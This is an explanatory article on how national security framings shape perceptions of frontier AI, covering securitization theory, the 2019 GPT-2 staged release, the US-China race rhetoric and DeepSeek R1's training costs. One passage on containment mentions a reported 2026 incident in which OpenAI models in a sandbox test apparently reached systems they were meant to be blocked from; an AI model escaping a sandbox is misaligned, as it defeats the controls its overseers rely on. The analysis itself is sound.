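# How national security framings of frontier AI models shape public and policy perception of their risks

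## What it means to frame an AI model as a national security matter

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given date. Developers, officials and journalists often frame these models as national security matters, describing them as possible weapons, as assets that a country must hold before its rivals do, or as things that must be contained. This framing goes back at least to 2019, when the American company OpenAI at first withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2, and it spread in 2025 and 2026. *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Mahmood, 15 May 2026) declared that the releases of new AI products "are now national security events". Four weeks later, the US commerce secretary ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from two of its Claude models. *Gatekeeping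 the Frontier* (Hurel, 2026), a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, describes that order and a White House order from earlier the same month as the clearest signs yet that decisions about who may use such models are moving out of open political debate.

People did not always talk about AI as a national security matter. Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, observes that policymakers had long regarded chips, cloud computing and telecommunications as security matters but understood AI mainly as a social upheaval that would change work, education and creativity. This describes the wider public debate better than it describes policymakers' views, since the United States already had a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2019.

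What counts as a national security matter depends on who is defining it. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), a scheme for scoring AI policies, uses the term only for protecting the United States from adversaries who use AI for espionage, cyberwarfare, disinformation or military advantage. It puts harm to people and the public from the deployment of AI under a separate heading, "safety and security", along with the tests, incident reports and audits that might prevent it. By that division, a model that helps someone break into a hospital's computers is a safety problem if the user is a thief and a national security problem if the user is a foreign intelligence service, even if the model does exactly the same thing for both. Few people keep to this division in practice. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research and policy agenda, includes a clearer shared vocabulary for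 "AI security" among its strategic priorities.

### Framing

Scholars of political communication use the word "framing" for choosing one such description over another. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) gives a widely used definition. Under this definition, a writer frames a subject by selecting certain aspects of it and making them "more salient", or harder for a reader to overlook, in order to promote a particular view of what the problem is, what causes it, how to judge it morally, and what to do about it.

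Suppose a company announces that its new model finds flaws in software faster than human experts do. One reporter writes about the vendors who sold faulty software for years, another about the experts who may lose their jobs, and a third about a hostile state that might find the flaws first. All three stories can be accurate, but each has a different villain and a different obvious remedy (liability for vendors, help for workers, limits on who may use the model). Every account of a technical result includes some facts and omits others, so the useful way to check a frame is to ask whether a reader would have wanted to know what it leaves out.

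Framing AI as a national security matter does not determine which policy follows. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Amazon's advice to the US government that open markets and "technological dynamism" best serve national security. Appeals to national security thus supported light regulation in 2025 and an access ban in 2026. The article argues that once policymakers equate a lead in AI with national security, choices with several legitimate answers become "binary questions of national survival", and regulation looks like surrender. This is an argument about rhetoric, and it would take surveys and experiments to show how much audiences respond to such frames.

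### Securitization

A group of international relations scholars in Copenhagen went further and claimed that security language can change what a government is allowed to do. They called the process *securitization*, a word Ole Wæver borrowed from banking in 1989. It turns an issue into a security threat and so justifies exceptional measures. Wæver, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*.

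In securitization theory, a securitizing actor, such as a minister or a chief executive, presents something as a threat to the survival of a valued "referent object", which is usually a state but can be a way of life or the whole of humanity. The actor asks an audience to accept exceptional measures, such as secrecy, emergency powers or a ban without the usual hearing. If the audience agrees, the issue leaves ordinary politics, where people bargain over costs and benefits. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory*, an introduction for students, offers three questions to ask about any such claim: security for whom, from what, and by whom? It also explains that the theorists cared so much about words because they held that calling something a security matter is itself an act, like making a promise or naming a ship.

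In Mahmood's article, for example, he is the actor, the threat comes from AI systems that uncover thousands of software flaws, and the referent object is the United States with its infrastructure. The audience is presumably the government, since his title calls for a national strategy. So far the article is only a securitizing move, an attempt that succeeds if its audience accepts the claim and acts on it.

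Securitization theory leaves open whether a threat is real. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka begin *‘Securitization’ revisited*, their survey of the field, with George W. Bush, who persuaded a majority of Americans that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction ready for use. The securitization succeeded even though the claim was false. An accurate warning that persuades nobody, on the other hand, counts as a failed securitization. So showing that a company or ministry has securitized an AI model does not establish whether the model is dangerous. Balzacq (2011) argues in *Securitization Theory* that because people take part in defining threats, leaders are responsible for the definition as well as for how well they deal with the threat.

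The audience is the weakest part of securitization theory. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde wrote that "the issue is securitized only if and when the audience accepts it as such", but they said little about who the audience is or how to tell when it has accepted something. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka review other scholars' attempts to fix this. One proposal is to treat a change of policy as the sign of acceptance, but that leaves open how big the change must be. Another divides the audience into the public, the elite, the technocrats and the scientists, each with its own expectations. Paul Roe studied the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003 and found that Tony Blair never won the public's moral support but did win Parliament's formal agreement. The three reviewers add that researchers have mostly studied cases where securitization succeeded, so scholars know less about the attempts that failed.

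The audience is even harder to identify for frontier models. Hurel points out that the White House order of June 2026 provides for a government preview of certain models before anyone else sees them, and that a classified threshold determines which models qualify. Outsiders cannot read this criterion, so they cannot accept or reject it. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that security agencies in general can control the framing by classifying information and restricting who takes part in strategic programmes. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system with broadly human abilities.) The paper counts US export controls on semiconductors, limits on Chinese investment and visa restrictions on Chinese AI researchers as successful securitization.

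Later scholars doubted that securitization requires a dramatic speech. In work often grouped under the name Paris School, they studied police officers, border guards and intelligence analysts, and found that issues also become security matters through databases, forms and ordinary laws. One of the studies in *‘Securitization’ revisited* concerns airport waiting zones, where travellers have fewer rights than they would a few metres away. Routine legislation created these zones without any emergency. Balzacq concludes that security problems can grow out of practices that nobody designed to produce them. For AI, this means also examining routine measures such as reporting thresholds, testing agreements and clauses in procurement contracts. But if any form that mentions security counts as securitization, it becomes difficult to name a policy that does not.

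Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, tried to trace this passage into routine by counting words. In official texts on AI from the European Union, the United States and China, dated 2023 to 2025, they measured which terms occur within 15 words of each other more often than their overall frequency would predict. The term most closely associated with "safety" was "health" in the European texts (0.517), "robustness" in the American ones (0.383) and "stability" in the Chinese ones (0.242), where the word for safety, *anquan*, also means security. Guo and Zhang infer that the three governments share a vocabulary but regulate different things: in the EU a product to certify, in the US a system to optimise, and in China an infrastructure on which social order depends. Word distances are limited evidence for so broad a conclusion, but an American and a Chinese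 official who sign a sentence about "AI safety" may well have different things in mind.

### Threat logic and risk logic

The language also varies within a single country. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, collected 25 "speech acts" from the United States: government documents, statements by scientific and technical organisations and individual experts, and news articles, mostly from CNN and *The New York Times*. They labelled passages using a set of 30 codes and counted how often each code occurred and which codes occurred together.

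They sorted the government texts by two ways of talking about security. Threat logic names an adversary, stresses urgency and justifies exceptional measures. Risk logic describes conditions that could lead to harm, often without naming an enemy, and calls for precaution and regulation. Both differ from normal politics, which treats an issue as one good to trade off against others. Two of the 25 texts fit that category, including a 2024 State Department speech that named no threat or risk. Word counts support the distinction. "Regulation" appeared together with "risk" 66 times, with "threat" 7 times and with "adversary" once, while "militarization" appeared with "adversary" 18 times.

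The difference is clearest between two official documents: the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which advised the president and Congress, and President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Of the codes that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attached to the commission's report, 10.67% were "militarization" and 3.34% were "regulation". In the executive order, "militarization" made up 1.60% of the codes and "regulation" 20.32%. A 2020 Congressional Research Service report on AI and national security leaned further towards the military than the commission's report, with 43.7% for "militarization".

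It is less certain why the documents differ. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think institutions matter most, since defence bodies speak of threats because their job is to deal with them. They also consider the party in power, since most of the threat-minded texts date from Donald Trump's first term and the risk-minded ones from Biden's. But they call that evidence inconclusive and note that Trump's 2020 order on AI in federal agencies mostly follows risk logic. The documents' different purposes are a plainer explanation that would account for much of the gap. An executive order instructs agencies, so it will contain a good deal of regulation, while a national security commission has a mandate to write about defence. Four years of technical change also lie between the two documents.

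A corpus of 25 texts cannot show how common security talk about AI is. The government search looked for documents that dealt explicitly with AI in connection with national security, technological risk or emerging threats, so it largely missed what else officials said about AI. The two authors report no check on whether a second person would have coded the passages the same way. They work at the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, which supported the research and has a view on how seriously to take such risks. Word counts also do not show who believed what the texts said. The findings depend heavily on which texts are chosen, too. Guo and Zhang's American corpus also contains Biden's order, yet the five most influential terms in it, by their measure of connections, were education, employment, finance, justice and health. None of these terms names an adversary.

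Despite these doubts, the distinction between threat logic and risk logic is easy to apply to a single document, and it has consequences. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer risk logic, because threat logic lets governments bypass normal procedure and draws resources away from other needs. They concede that risk logic creates a vague and permanent sense of insecurity that people come to accept as normal. They also argue that many AI policies need no securitization. Biden's order required developers of models above a certain size to report on their training and tests, and drug makers and aircraft manufacturers follow similar rules without anyone invoking national survival. But they doubt that a regime in which the state registers, monitors and controls every capable model could come about without securitization first.

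### Protecting a state and protecting humanity

The scientists and technical organisations in the same study mostly wanted to protect something larger than the United States. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The referent object in that statement is humanity, and securitization on that scale is called macrosecuritization. It can follow either threat logic or risk logic. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells find threat logic in the extinction statement and risk logic in the declarations of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of expert meetings. Those declarations warn of catastrophe but call for research and international governance. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, instead argued in his 2024 essay "Situational Awareness" that the United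 States must defend the "free world" against rivals such as China.

The two aims can conflict. A government that fears a rival will want the most powerful models first, and such a race leaves less room for caution or treaties. In 2024, for example, a congressional commission proposed an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. At the extreme, a state might bomb another's data centres to stop it from gaining a decisive lead. Humanity, unlike a nation, has no opponent to define itself against, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite the political scientist Nathan Sears's finding that great-power rivalry has been the main reason earlier attempts to securitize dangers to all of humanity failed.

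But the aims can also coincide, and this is the best argument for the national frame. If the US government, worried about terrorists, makes AI companies block help with biological weapons, people in every other country are safer too. If it makes companies guard their models' weights (the trained parameters, which are in effect the model itself) to stop its rival China from copying them, the weights also become harder for criminals to steal. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite biological weapons as a precedent, since states first dismantled their programmes for reasons of national security and only later negotiated a convention. This precedent is only partly encouraging, because states gave up those weapons when they judged it to be in their own interest, whereas several governments now judge that they need more AI.

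### Three meanings of containment

Much of the security discussion of AI is about keeping a model "contained", a word used for three very different arrangements. A company can restrict a release by publishing a model in steps, or giving it only to selected users, so that it can watch the effects before everyone has access. A government can impose an export control that forbids the company to supply the model to certain foreigners. Engineers can run a model in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to keep a program away from outside systems.

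Restricted releases and export controls both limit who can use a model. The model stays on the company's servers, and containment fails when the wrong person gets an account or a copy. Hurel treats both measures as gatekeeping, and she worries about who sets the criteria and whether anyone can appeal. An export control can also restrict more people than it targets. After the export order of June 2026, Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not easily separate foreigners from Americans among its users. Neither measure does much about an open-weight model, because anyone can download and run its parameters and nobody can recall the copies.

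A sandbox restricts which systems a program can reach. It fails when a model reaches a system the engineers meant to block, even if no unauthorised person has accessed the model. *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a column in the Cypriot newspaper Politis, describes a July 2026 incident that began with OpenAI models in a sandbox test, and presents it as a warning that the existing framework for managing national security risks may soon be obsolete. A reader who has just heard about export controls could easily take "escaped containment" to mean that a foreign power now has the model.

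### Test results, capabilities and operations

The other frequent confusion concerns what a model can do. For example, a company might give its model the source code of a program that hospitals use to exchange files, and tell it that the code contains a flaw. If the model points to the right line in 40 out of 100 runs, that test result holds for this program, this hint and this harness, meaning the software, tools and instructions the company used to run the model.

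Saying that the model has the *capability* to find flaws in software is a broader claim than reporting the result of one test. To support it, the company would have to test the model on other programs, without the hint, and with only the finished product instead of the source code. The first test could overstate or understate the model's ability. If the flaw was already public and the model had seen it in training, the 40% figure is too high. If the harness was clumsy, the model may have been able to find the flaw every time with better tools.

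To carry out an *operation*, an intruder has to find a hospital that runs the faulty version and reach it from outside, write attack code that works despite the machine's protections, get in without setting off an alarm, move from the file server to the computers that hold the patient records, and then steal or destroy something. A model that finds a flaw when given the source code has not entered a defended network. If each of those five steps had an even chance of success, about 3 in 100 attempts would succeed.

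A 3% chance of success is enough for an attacker who can easily try a thousand hospitals, and a model might improve the odds at every step. The test on the source code doesn't measure the later steps, but other tests give some information about them. In a red-team test, authorized people attack a system as real attackers would to find its weaknesses. On a cyber range, a model attacks a simulated network, though often one without active defenders. Hurel notes that the AI companies themselves acknowledge the limits of their evaluations: many are harmless stand-ins for the real task, the results vary with the harness and with chance, and a benchmark score doesn't establish how useful a model would be in a live operation. Mahmood's article, by contrast, goes from finding thousands of vulnerabilities to enabling sophisticated attacks in a single sentence. Attackers do need vulnerabilities, but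 after finding them they still have to carry out the operation.

Four questions separate these things in any real case, from GPT-2 onwards: what someone measured, what the company or official said about it, what was lost as others retold it, and what governments decided. In the invented case, the company measured 40 correct answers in 100 runs. It might truthfully say that its model can find flaws in software that hospitals rely on. A newspaper might then run a headline saying that AI can break into hospitals, without mentioning the source code or the hint, and a minister who has read only the headline might restrict the model. The restriction could still be wise, but the headline alone would not justify it.

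## OpenAI's withholding of GPT-2 in 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a nonprofit research group, announced GPT-2, a language model that continues whatever text a user gives it. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word, on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT. OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), reported record scores on several language tests for which the model had no specific training. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, GPT-2 got 63% right, compared with the previous record of 59% and human scores above 95%.

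The writing samples attracted more attention than the scores. GPT-2 continued two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes with a news story that named the species and invented a biologist from La Paz. *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019) mentioned that this sample reportedly took ten attempts. OpenAI said the model succeeded about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit, and less often on technical ones. It also admitted that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

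OpenAI published a technical paper, the code for generating text and a version of GPT-2 with about 8% of the full model's parameters. It withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset, citing "our concerns about malicious applications of the technology". The uses it listed were misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, and spam and phishing. It called the decision an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It also wrote that some researchers could already reproduce the results, but that withholding the model would limit how many did so at first and give the field more time to discuss what should follow.

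### How the headlines told it

The next day, the British newspaper The Independent ran Cockburn's article under the headline "AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators". Gizmodo's headline said that a company backed by Elon Musk claimed to have built a text generator "Too Dangerous to Release", and Futurism linked to a Wired story headed "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public". OpenAI had not used the words "too dangerous" in its post.

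"Too dangerous to release" is an understandable shorthand for withholding a model for fear of malicious use, but it leaves out OpenAI's doubt about its own decision and its expectation that others would soon build the same thing. It also presents a worry about a kind of technology as a finding about one model. The Next Web reported OpenAI's later clarification that it had not known GPT-2 to be dangerous but had been unable to rule it out, and that its concern was with text generators in general.

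The same article laid part of the blame on OpenAI, which had emailed selected journalists a briefing under embargo. Half of the email was about GPT-2 and half was about the ethics of releasing AI models in general, so reporters easily merged the two. The Next Web judged that most of the reporting beneath the headlines was careful. Cockburn's article, for example, accurately quotes OpenAI's stated reason several paragraphs below a headline that attributes a stronger reason to the company.

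News outlets still used the label "too dangerous" when OpenAI released the full model in November 2019. The Independent ran the headline *AI deemed 'too dangerous to release' makes it out into the world* (Griffin, 2019), and The Verge described GPT-2 as the AI that OpenAI "said was too dangerous to share".

### The staged release

In May 2019 OpenAI called its policy "staged release", meaning that it would publish a family of models gradually so that people had time to study each one before the next came out. It released a 355-million-parameter model that month, a 774-million-parameter model in August and, as Synced (2019) reported, the full 1.5-billion-parameter model on 5 November. Meanwhile, it lent the larger models to outside partners under legal agreements and published about 250,000 text samples from each of the four models, so that other researchers could work on detecting machine-written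 text without having the models.

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University tested whether readers believed what GPT-2 wrote. In its August update, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real articles from The New York Times. A footnote added that a person had picked out some of the generated samples before readers saw them, to imitate how a disinformation team would work, so the 72% reflects human selection as well as the model's writing. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) repeated the comparison with the Times without mentioning this selection.

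A second Cornell survey compared the models with one another. Readers rated the 355-million-parameter model 6.07 out of 10 for credibility, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI wrote in November that the small gain between the last two made it more inclined to publish the full model.

Comparing the larger model with the August one was sound for a single release, because the August model was already public and the question was how much harm the larger one could add. But if a developer compares each model only with the last one, the potential harm can accumulate over several releases without the developer ever deciding that the total is acceptable. In August, OpenAI had drawn the opposite conclusion from the first Cornell result, saying that such findings made it "generally more cautious" about releasing language models.

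OpenAI built a classifier that recognised text from the full model about 95% of the time, which it said was too low to rely on alone. If a website screened a million posts, of which 10,000 were machine-written, a detector that was right about 95% of both kinds would catch 9,500 of the machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 that people wrote. More than four out of five flagged posts would be false alarms. At 99.9% accuracy, the number of false alarms would drop to 990. OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would need to be between 99.9% and 99.99% accurate. It also found that text from larger models was harder to detect, and that training a language model further on new material made detection less accurate.

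Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism fine-tuned GPT-2 models on texts from four ideological positions (white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism and anarchism), and the models produced synthetic propaganda for each. The work showed that someone with the model and a collection of texts could generate propaganda, but not that it would persuade anyone or that extremist groups, whose members can write their own, would find it worth the effort.

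OpenAI said in November that it had seen "no strong evidence" of actual misuse. It had found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. It conceded that it could not know of every threat. People who run disinformation campaigns have good reason to hide their tools, and with 95% detection accuracy OpenAI could not have reliably recognised their output. For most of those nine months, only the weaker versions had been public. The finding is still some evidence against crude and widespread abuse, which would probably have come to light.

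### Publicity stunt or rehearsal

Critics accused OpenAI of using claims of danger as marketing almost as soon as it announced GPT-2. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, published the day after the announcement, Howard (2019) wrote that academic researchers in language processing had reacted mostly with hostility. They said the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to generate media hype.

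Some critics were too harsh about GPT-2's abilities. KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) doubted that a colleague would have believed, a week earlier, that a machine had written the model's story about unicorns. Some suspected that GPT-2 had memorised its text, but its samples shared fewer word sequences with the training data than human-written text from the test set did. Critics had a better point about the danger. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, joked that every new human can also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop making babies. But OpenAI was worried about abusive text "at scale", and people cannot write thousands of articles at almost no cost. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* gave a similar reply, arguing that faking media had never been so easy and that the public had never depended so much on social media for facts.

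The evidence on whether OpenAI withheld GPT-2 for publicity is mixed. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained that journalists got to try the large model before the announcement while no researcher he knew of did, and he concluded that OpenAI had "intentionally" blown the story up. The February post ended by inviting readers to apply for jobs. By August, MIT Technology Review was describing OpenAI as a for-profit laboratory, which gave outsiders another reason for suspicion. But a pure publicity stunt would not have required months of partner studies, and OpenAI eventually gave the model away. OpenAI certainly gained attention by withholding the model, but nobody outside the organisation has shown whether that was its aim, and it could have been both sincerely worried and keen on publicity.

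Other critics cared more about open research. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* described the announcement as the end of OpenAI's "love affair with open source". Vanya Cohen, a recent graduate of Brown University, argued that withholding the model delayed countermeasures more than it delayed copying, because large language models were the best tools for detecting the text they generate. Between the August and November releases, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues announced in *OpenGPT-2* that they had replicated the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and they published the weights. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip maker Nvidia had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters.

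The barrier to copying GPT-2 was therefore low, though not trivial. Connor Leahy, who built his own copy, reported in an *Addendum* that it matched GPT-2 in most technical details but performed significantly worse. Cohen's point about countermeasures is only partly right, because OpenAI had published in May a large collection of the full model's output. Researchers could train a detector on that output, but they could not use it to study how the model behaves after further training.

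Others had copied the model before OpenAI released it, so the delay explains little of the lack of observed misuse. The defenders' best argument was that the delay set a precedent for later, higher-stakes research. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that if researchers ever built artificial general intelligence, they would need "a huge amount of historical examples" of how to handle such research, and that OpenAI was creating some because none existed. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought staged release was of little use for a model so easy to replicate but might be valuable as a precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

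Other developers soon followed OpenAI's example. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the largest versions of their text generator, Grover. The start-up AI21 Labs published only a small version of its model, and the software company Hugging Face decided not to release a large one. In November 2019, OpenAI noted that others had released larger models than GPT-2, but said it was completing its staged release anyway to give the field a full test case of the process.

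In August 2019, OpenAI said that misuse of the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model or a partner's findings could change its release plans, but it did not say in advance what result would stop the next release. Later developers could therefore treat the staged release as a rehearsal for releasing a dangerous model slowly, but they could learn very little from it about when to withhold one.

The critics' fear for open research came closer to being realized with GPT-3, which appeared in 2020. An archived copy of Wikipedia's *GPT-2* records that OpenAI made the new model available only through an application programming interface (API). Developers send text to the company's servers and get text back, while OpenAI keeps the weights. This lets the company cut off abusers and charge for every use, so we can't tell from the API alone which of the two mattered more. *OpenAI’s new language generator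 GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless* quotes a public comment by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that "The GPT-3 hype is way too much." If OpenAI had learned in 2019 that alarm attracts customers, he made little use of it.

### Disinformation before national security

OpenAI did not mention national security or name a rival country in its posts on the four releases. It worried about liars, trolls and spammers, some of them "political in nature", and about readers no longer being able to trust what they found online. In June 2019 it testified to Congress about synthetic media. It also urged governments to monitor the spread and effects of AI more systematically, but did not ask them to decide who could use GPT-2. In Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's terms, this is risk logic, and a private laboratory imposed the exceptional measure on itself.

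Clark said in 2019 that it was "very clear" that the technology could be used for disinformation or propaganda if it matured, which he thought would take a year or two. Hurel quotes the remark in her RUSI commentary, where she treats the GPT-2 release as the precedent for Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos. She contrasts 2019, when people discussed standards that the whole field might share, with 2026, when each company set its own terms of access and the US government claimed a preview for itself.

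## The race with China and the release of DeepSeek R1

OpenAI named no rival country when it withheld GPT-2 in 2019, but in March 2025 it warned the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". By then American officials and companies routinely described AI development as a race between the United States and China, and they used this framing to argue both for restricting exports and for scrapping domestic rules.

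Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the fear of losing the race back to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American companies soon used this fear in their own arguments. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg appeared before senators after a scandal over Facebook users' data and told them that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.

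The NSCAI gave the idea official standing in its final report of March 2021. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was vice chair. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, they wrote that America "must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China", which they called "an AI peer in many areas". They asked for $40 billion for AI research and perhaps $35 billion for chip factories. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found the same threat logic in the commission's interim report. But Klein reported in the South China Morning Post that the commissioners thought the United States could compete without ending joint research or all technology trade with China.

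### A race with a finish line

The commission described a long competition across many technologies. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a narrower idea spread in Washington, which Transformer breaks into three beliefs: that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. If all three are true, coming second is a disaster, and gaining a lead of even a few months justifies almost any sacrifice. If AGI arrives gradually, or a rival can copy it within a year, the contest looks more like the one over electricity or the internet, in which several countries did well.

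Leopold Aschenbrenner accepted all three beliefs in his June 2024 essay, *Situational Awareness*. According to an online *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he argued that AGI would speed up AI research so much that vastly superhuman systems would follow within about a year. Those systems would give their owner a decisive military advantage, and if China owned them, it might establish a stable totalitarian regime over the whole world. American work on safety would hardly matter if someone else stole the model's weights. Aschenbrenner therefore wanted much stricter security at the AI companies, which he accused of handing their secrets to the Chinese Communist Party "on a silver platter". He expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Transformer points out that he then started an investment fund that now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data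 centres. He profits if people believe him, though anyone who sincerely held his views would probably buy the same shares.

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published its *2024 Report to Congress*. The report's first recommendation, of 32, was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. The defence secretary would give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority in a system that obliges suppliers to fill urgent defence orders before others. All 12 commissioners, from both parties, voted for the report.

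The recommendation was named after the Manhattan Project, a secret wartime weapons programme, but it was mainly a plan to pay private companies. It also defined AGI in two incompatible ways, as systems "as good as or better than" humans in all cognitive domains and as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, but the report's nearly 800 pages mention AGI only a handful of times, always when recommending that the United States race to build it. Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) reported that two commissioners were still promoting the project in February 2025, by which time the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1 and given them a much better argument than any in their report.

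### What DeepSeek built

DeepSeek is a company in Hangzhou that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. In December 2024 it published the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which describes a general-purpose language model that the company judged comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3 that works through a problem at length before answering. The company claimed that R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's reasoning model o1. It released the weights of both models, so anyone could download them.

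The paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) begins with an experiment called R1-Zero. DeepSeek's researchers trained the V3 base model on mathematics, programming and science problems without showing it any worked human solutions. The model produced 16 answers to each problem, and a program checked whether each was correct and in the right format. Each answer's score was its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. For example, a correct answer might earn 1 point and a wrong one 0, ignoring the points for format. If 4 of the 16 are correct, each correct answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, it scores +3.87, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly.

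On the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of several answers. Its responses also grew longer, and it began to recheck its own work. But the responses were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1 itself, DeepSeek therefore added example conversations, further rounds of training and a reward for keeping to one language.

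R1 was a technical achievement, in large part because of its openness. OpenAI had shown a reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining how to make one, and four months later DeepSeek published a method for training one.

### What the training cost covered

The $5.6 million training cost that made DeepSeek famous comes from the V3 report, which had been public for almost a month when R1 was released. It does not include R1's own training. DeepSeek gave no figure for that until September 2025, when *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, appeared in Nature. DeepSeek calculated both figures by multiplying the hours its H800 chips ran by an assumed rent of $2 per hour.

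| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3, main training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| V3, extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| V3, final adjustments | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| R1-Zero, R1 and their training data | 147,000 | $0.294 million |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5.870 million |

DeepSeek wrote in the V3 report that its figure covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and trial experiments. The figure also leaves out salaries and the purchase of the chips. The company trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which would cost about $61 million at an illustrative price of $30,000 each. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* notes that outside estimates for the whole V3 project range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars.

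Others soon dropped these qualifications. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), published in February, repeated the $5.6 million figure and equated it to one fiftieth of the cost of comparable models. A fairer comparison is between single training runs. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, took 30.84 million chip-hours to train on somewhat better chips. That is about 11 times as many as V3 needed.

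The same thing happened in September, when Business Today's *DeepSeek Says It Trained AI for Just US$294,000, Shaking Up Global Tech* (2025) reported that training R1 took 80 hours on 512 chips. At $2 per chip per hour, that comes to only about $82,000. Most of the rest of the $294,000 paid for R1-Zero. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* added that the headline figure excluded roughly $6 million spent on the base model.

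The number is plausible, though some people suspected that DeepSeek had invented it. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each word or word fragment (token) it processes, a design called mixture of experts. Training takes roughly six calculations per active parameter per token, so 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens require about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. If every parameter were active, training would take 18 times as many. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) made a more careful estimate of this kind and got 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. The figure is therefore roughly right for one training run, but it is not what it costs to build a company that can do such runs.

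### The Sputnik comparison

On 26 January 2025 the investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". The next day Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, lost about 17% of its market value, nearly $600 billion. Investors feared that companies would need fewer chips if good models were so cheap to train. President Trump described the release as a wake-up call for American industry.

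Comparing DeepSeek's R1 to Sputnik turned a commercial shock into a contest between governments. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, Americans learned that a rival was further ahead than they had thought, and their government responded by spending heavily on science. R1 also surprised people who had assumed that Chinese companies were far behind, but the comparison otherwise fits badly. Sputnik was a state project, and its rocket could also carry a nuclear warhead across the world. DeepSeek was a private company that explained its method and gave the model away. American companies could study and use R1 the day it came out, and by September 2025 people had downloaded it 10.9 million times from the platform Hugging Face alone.

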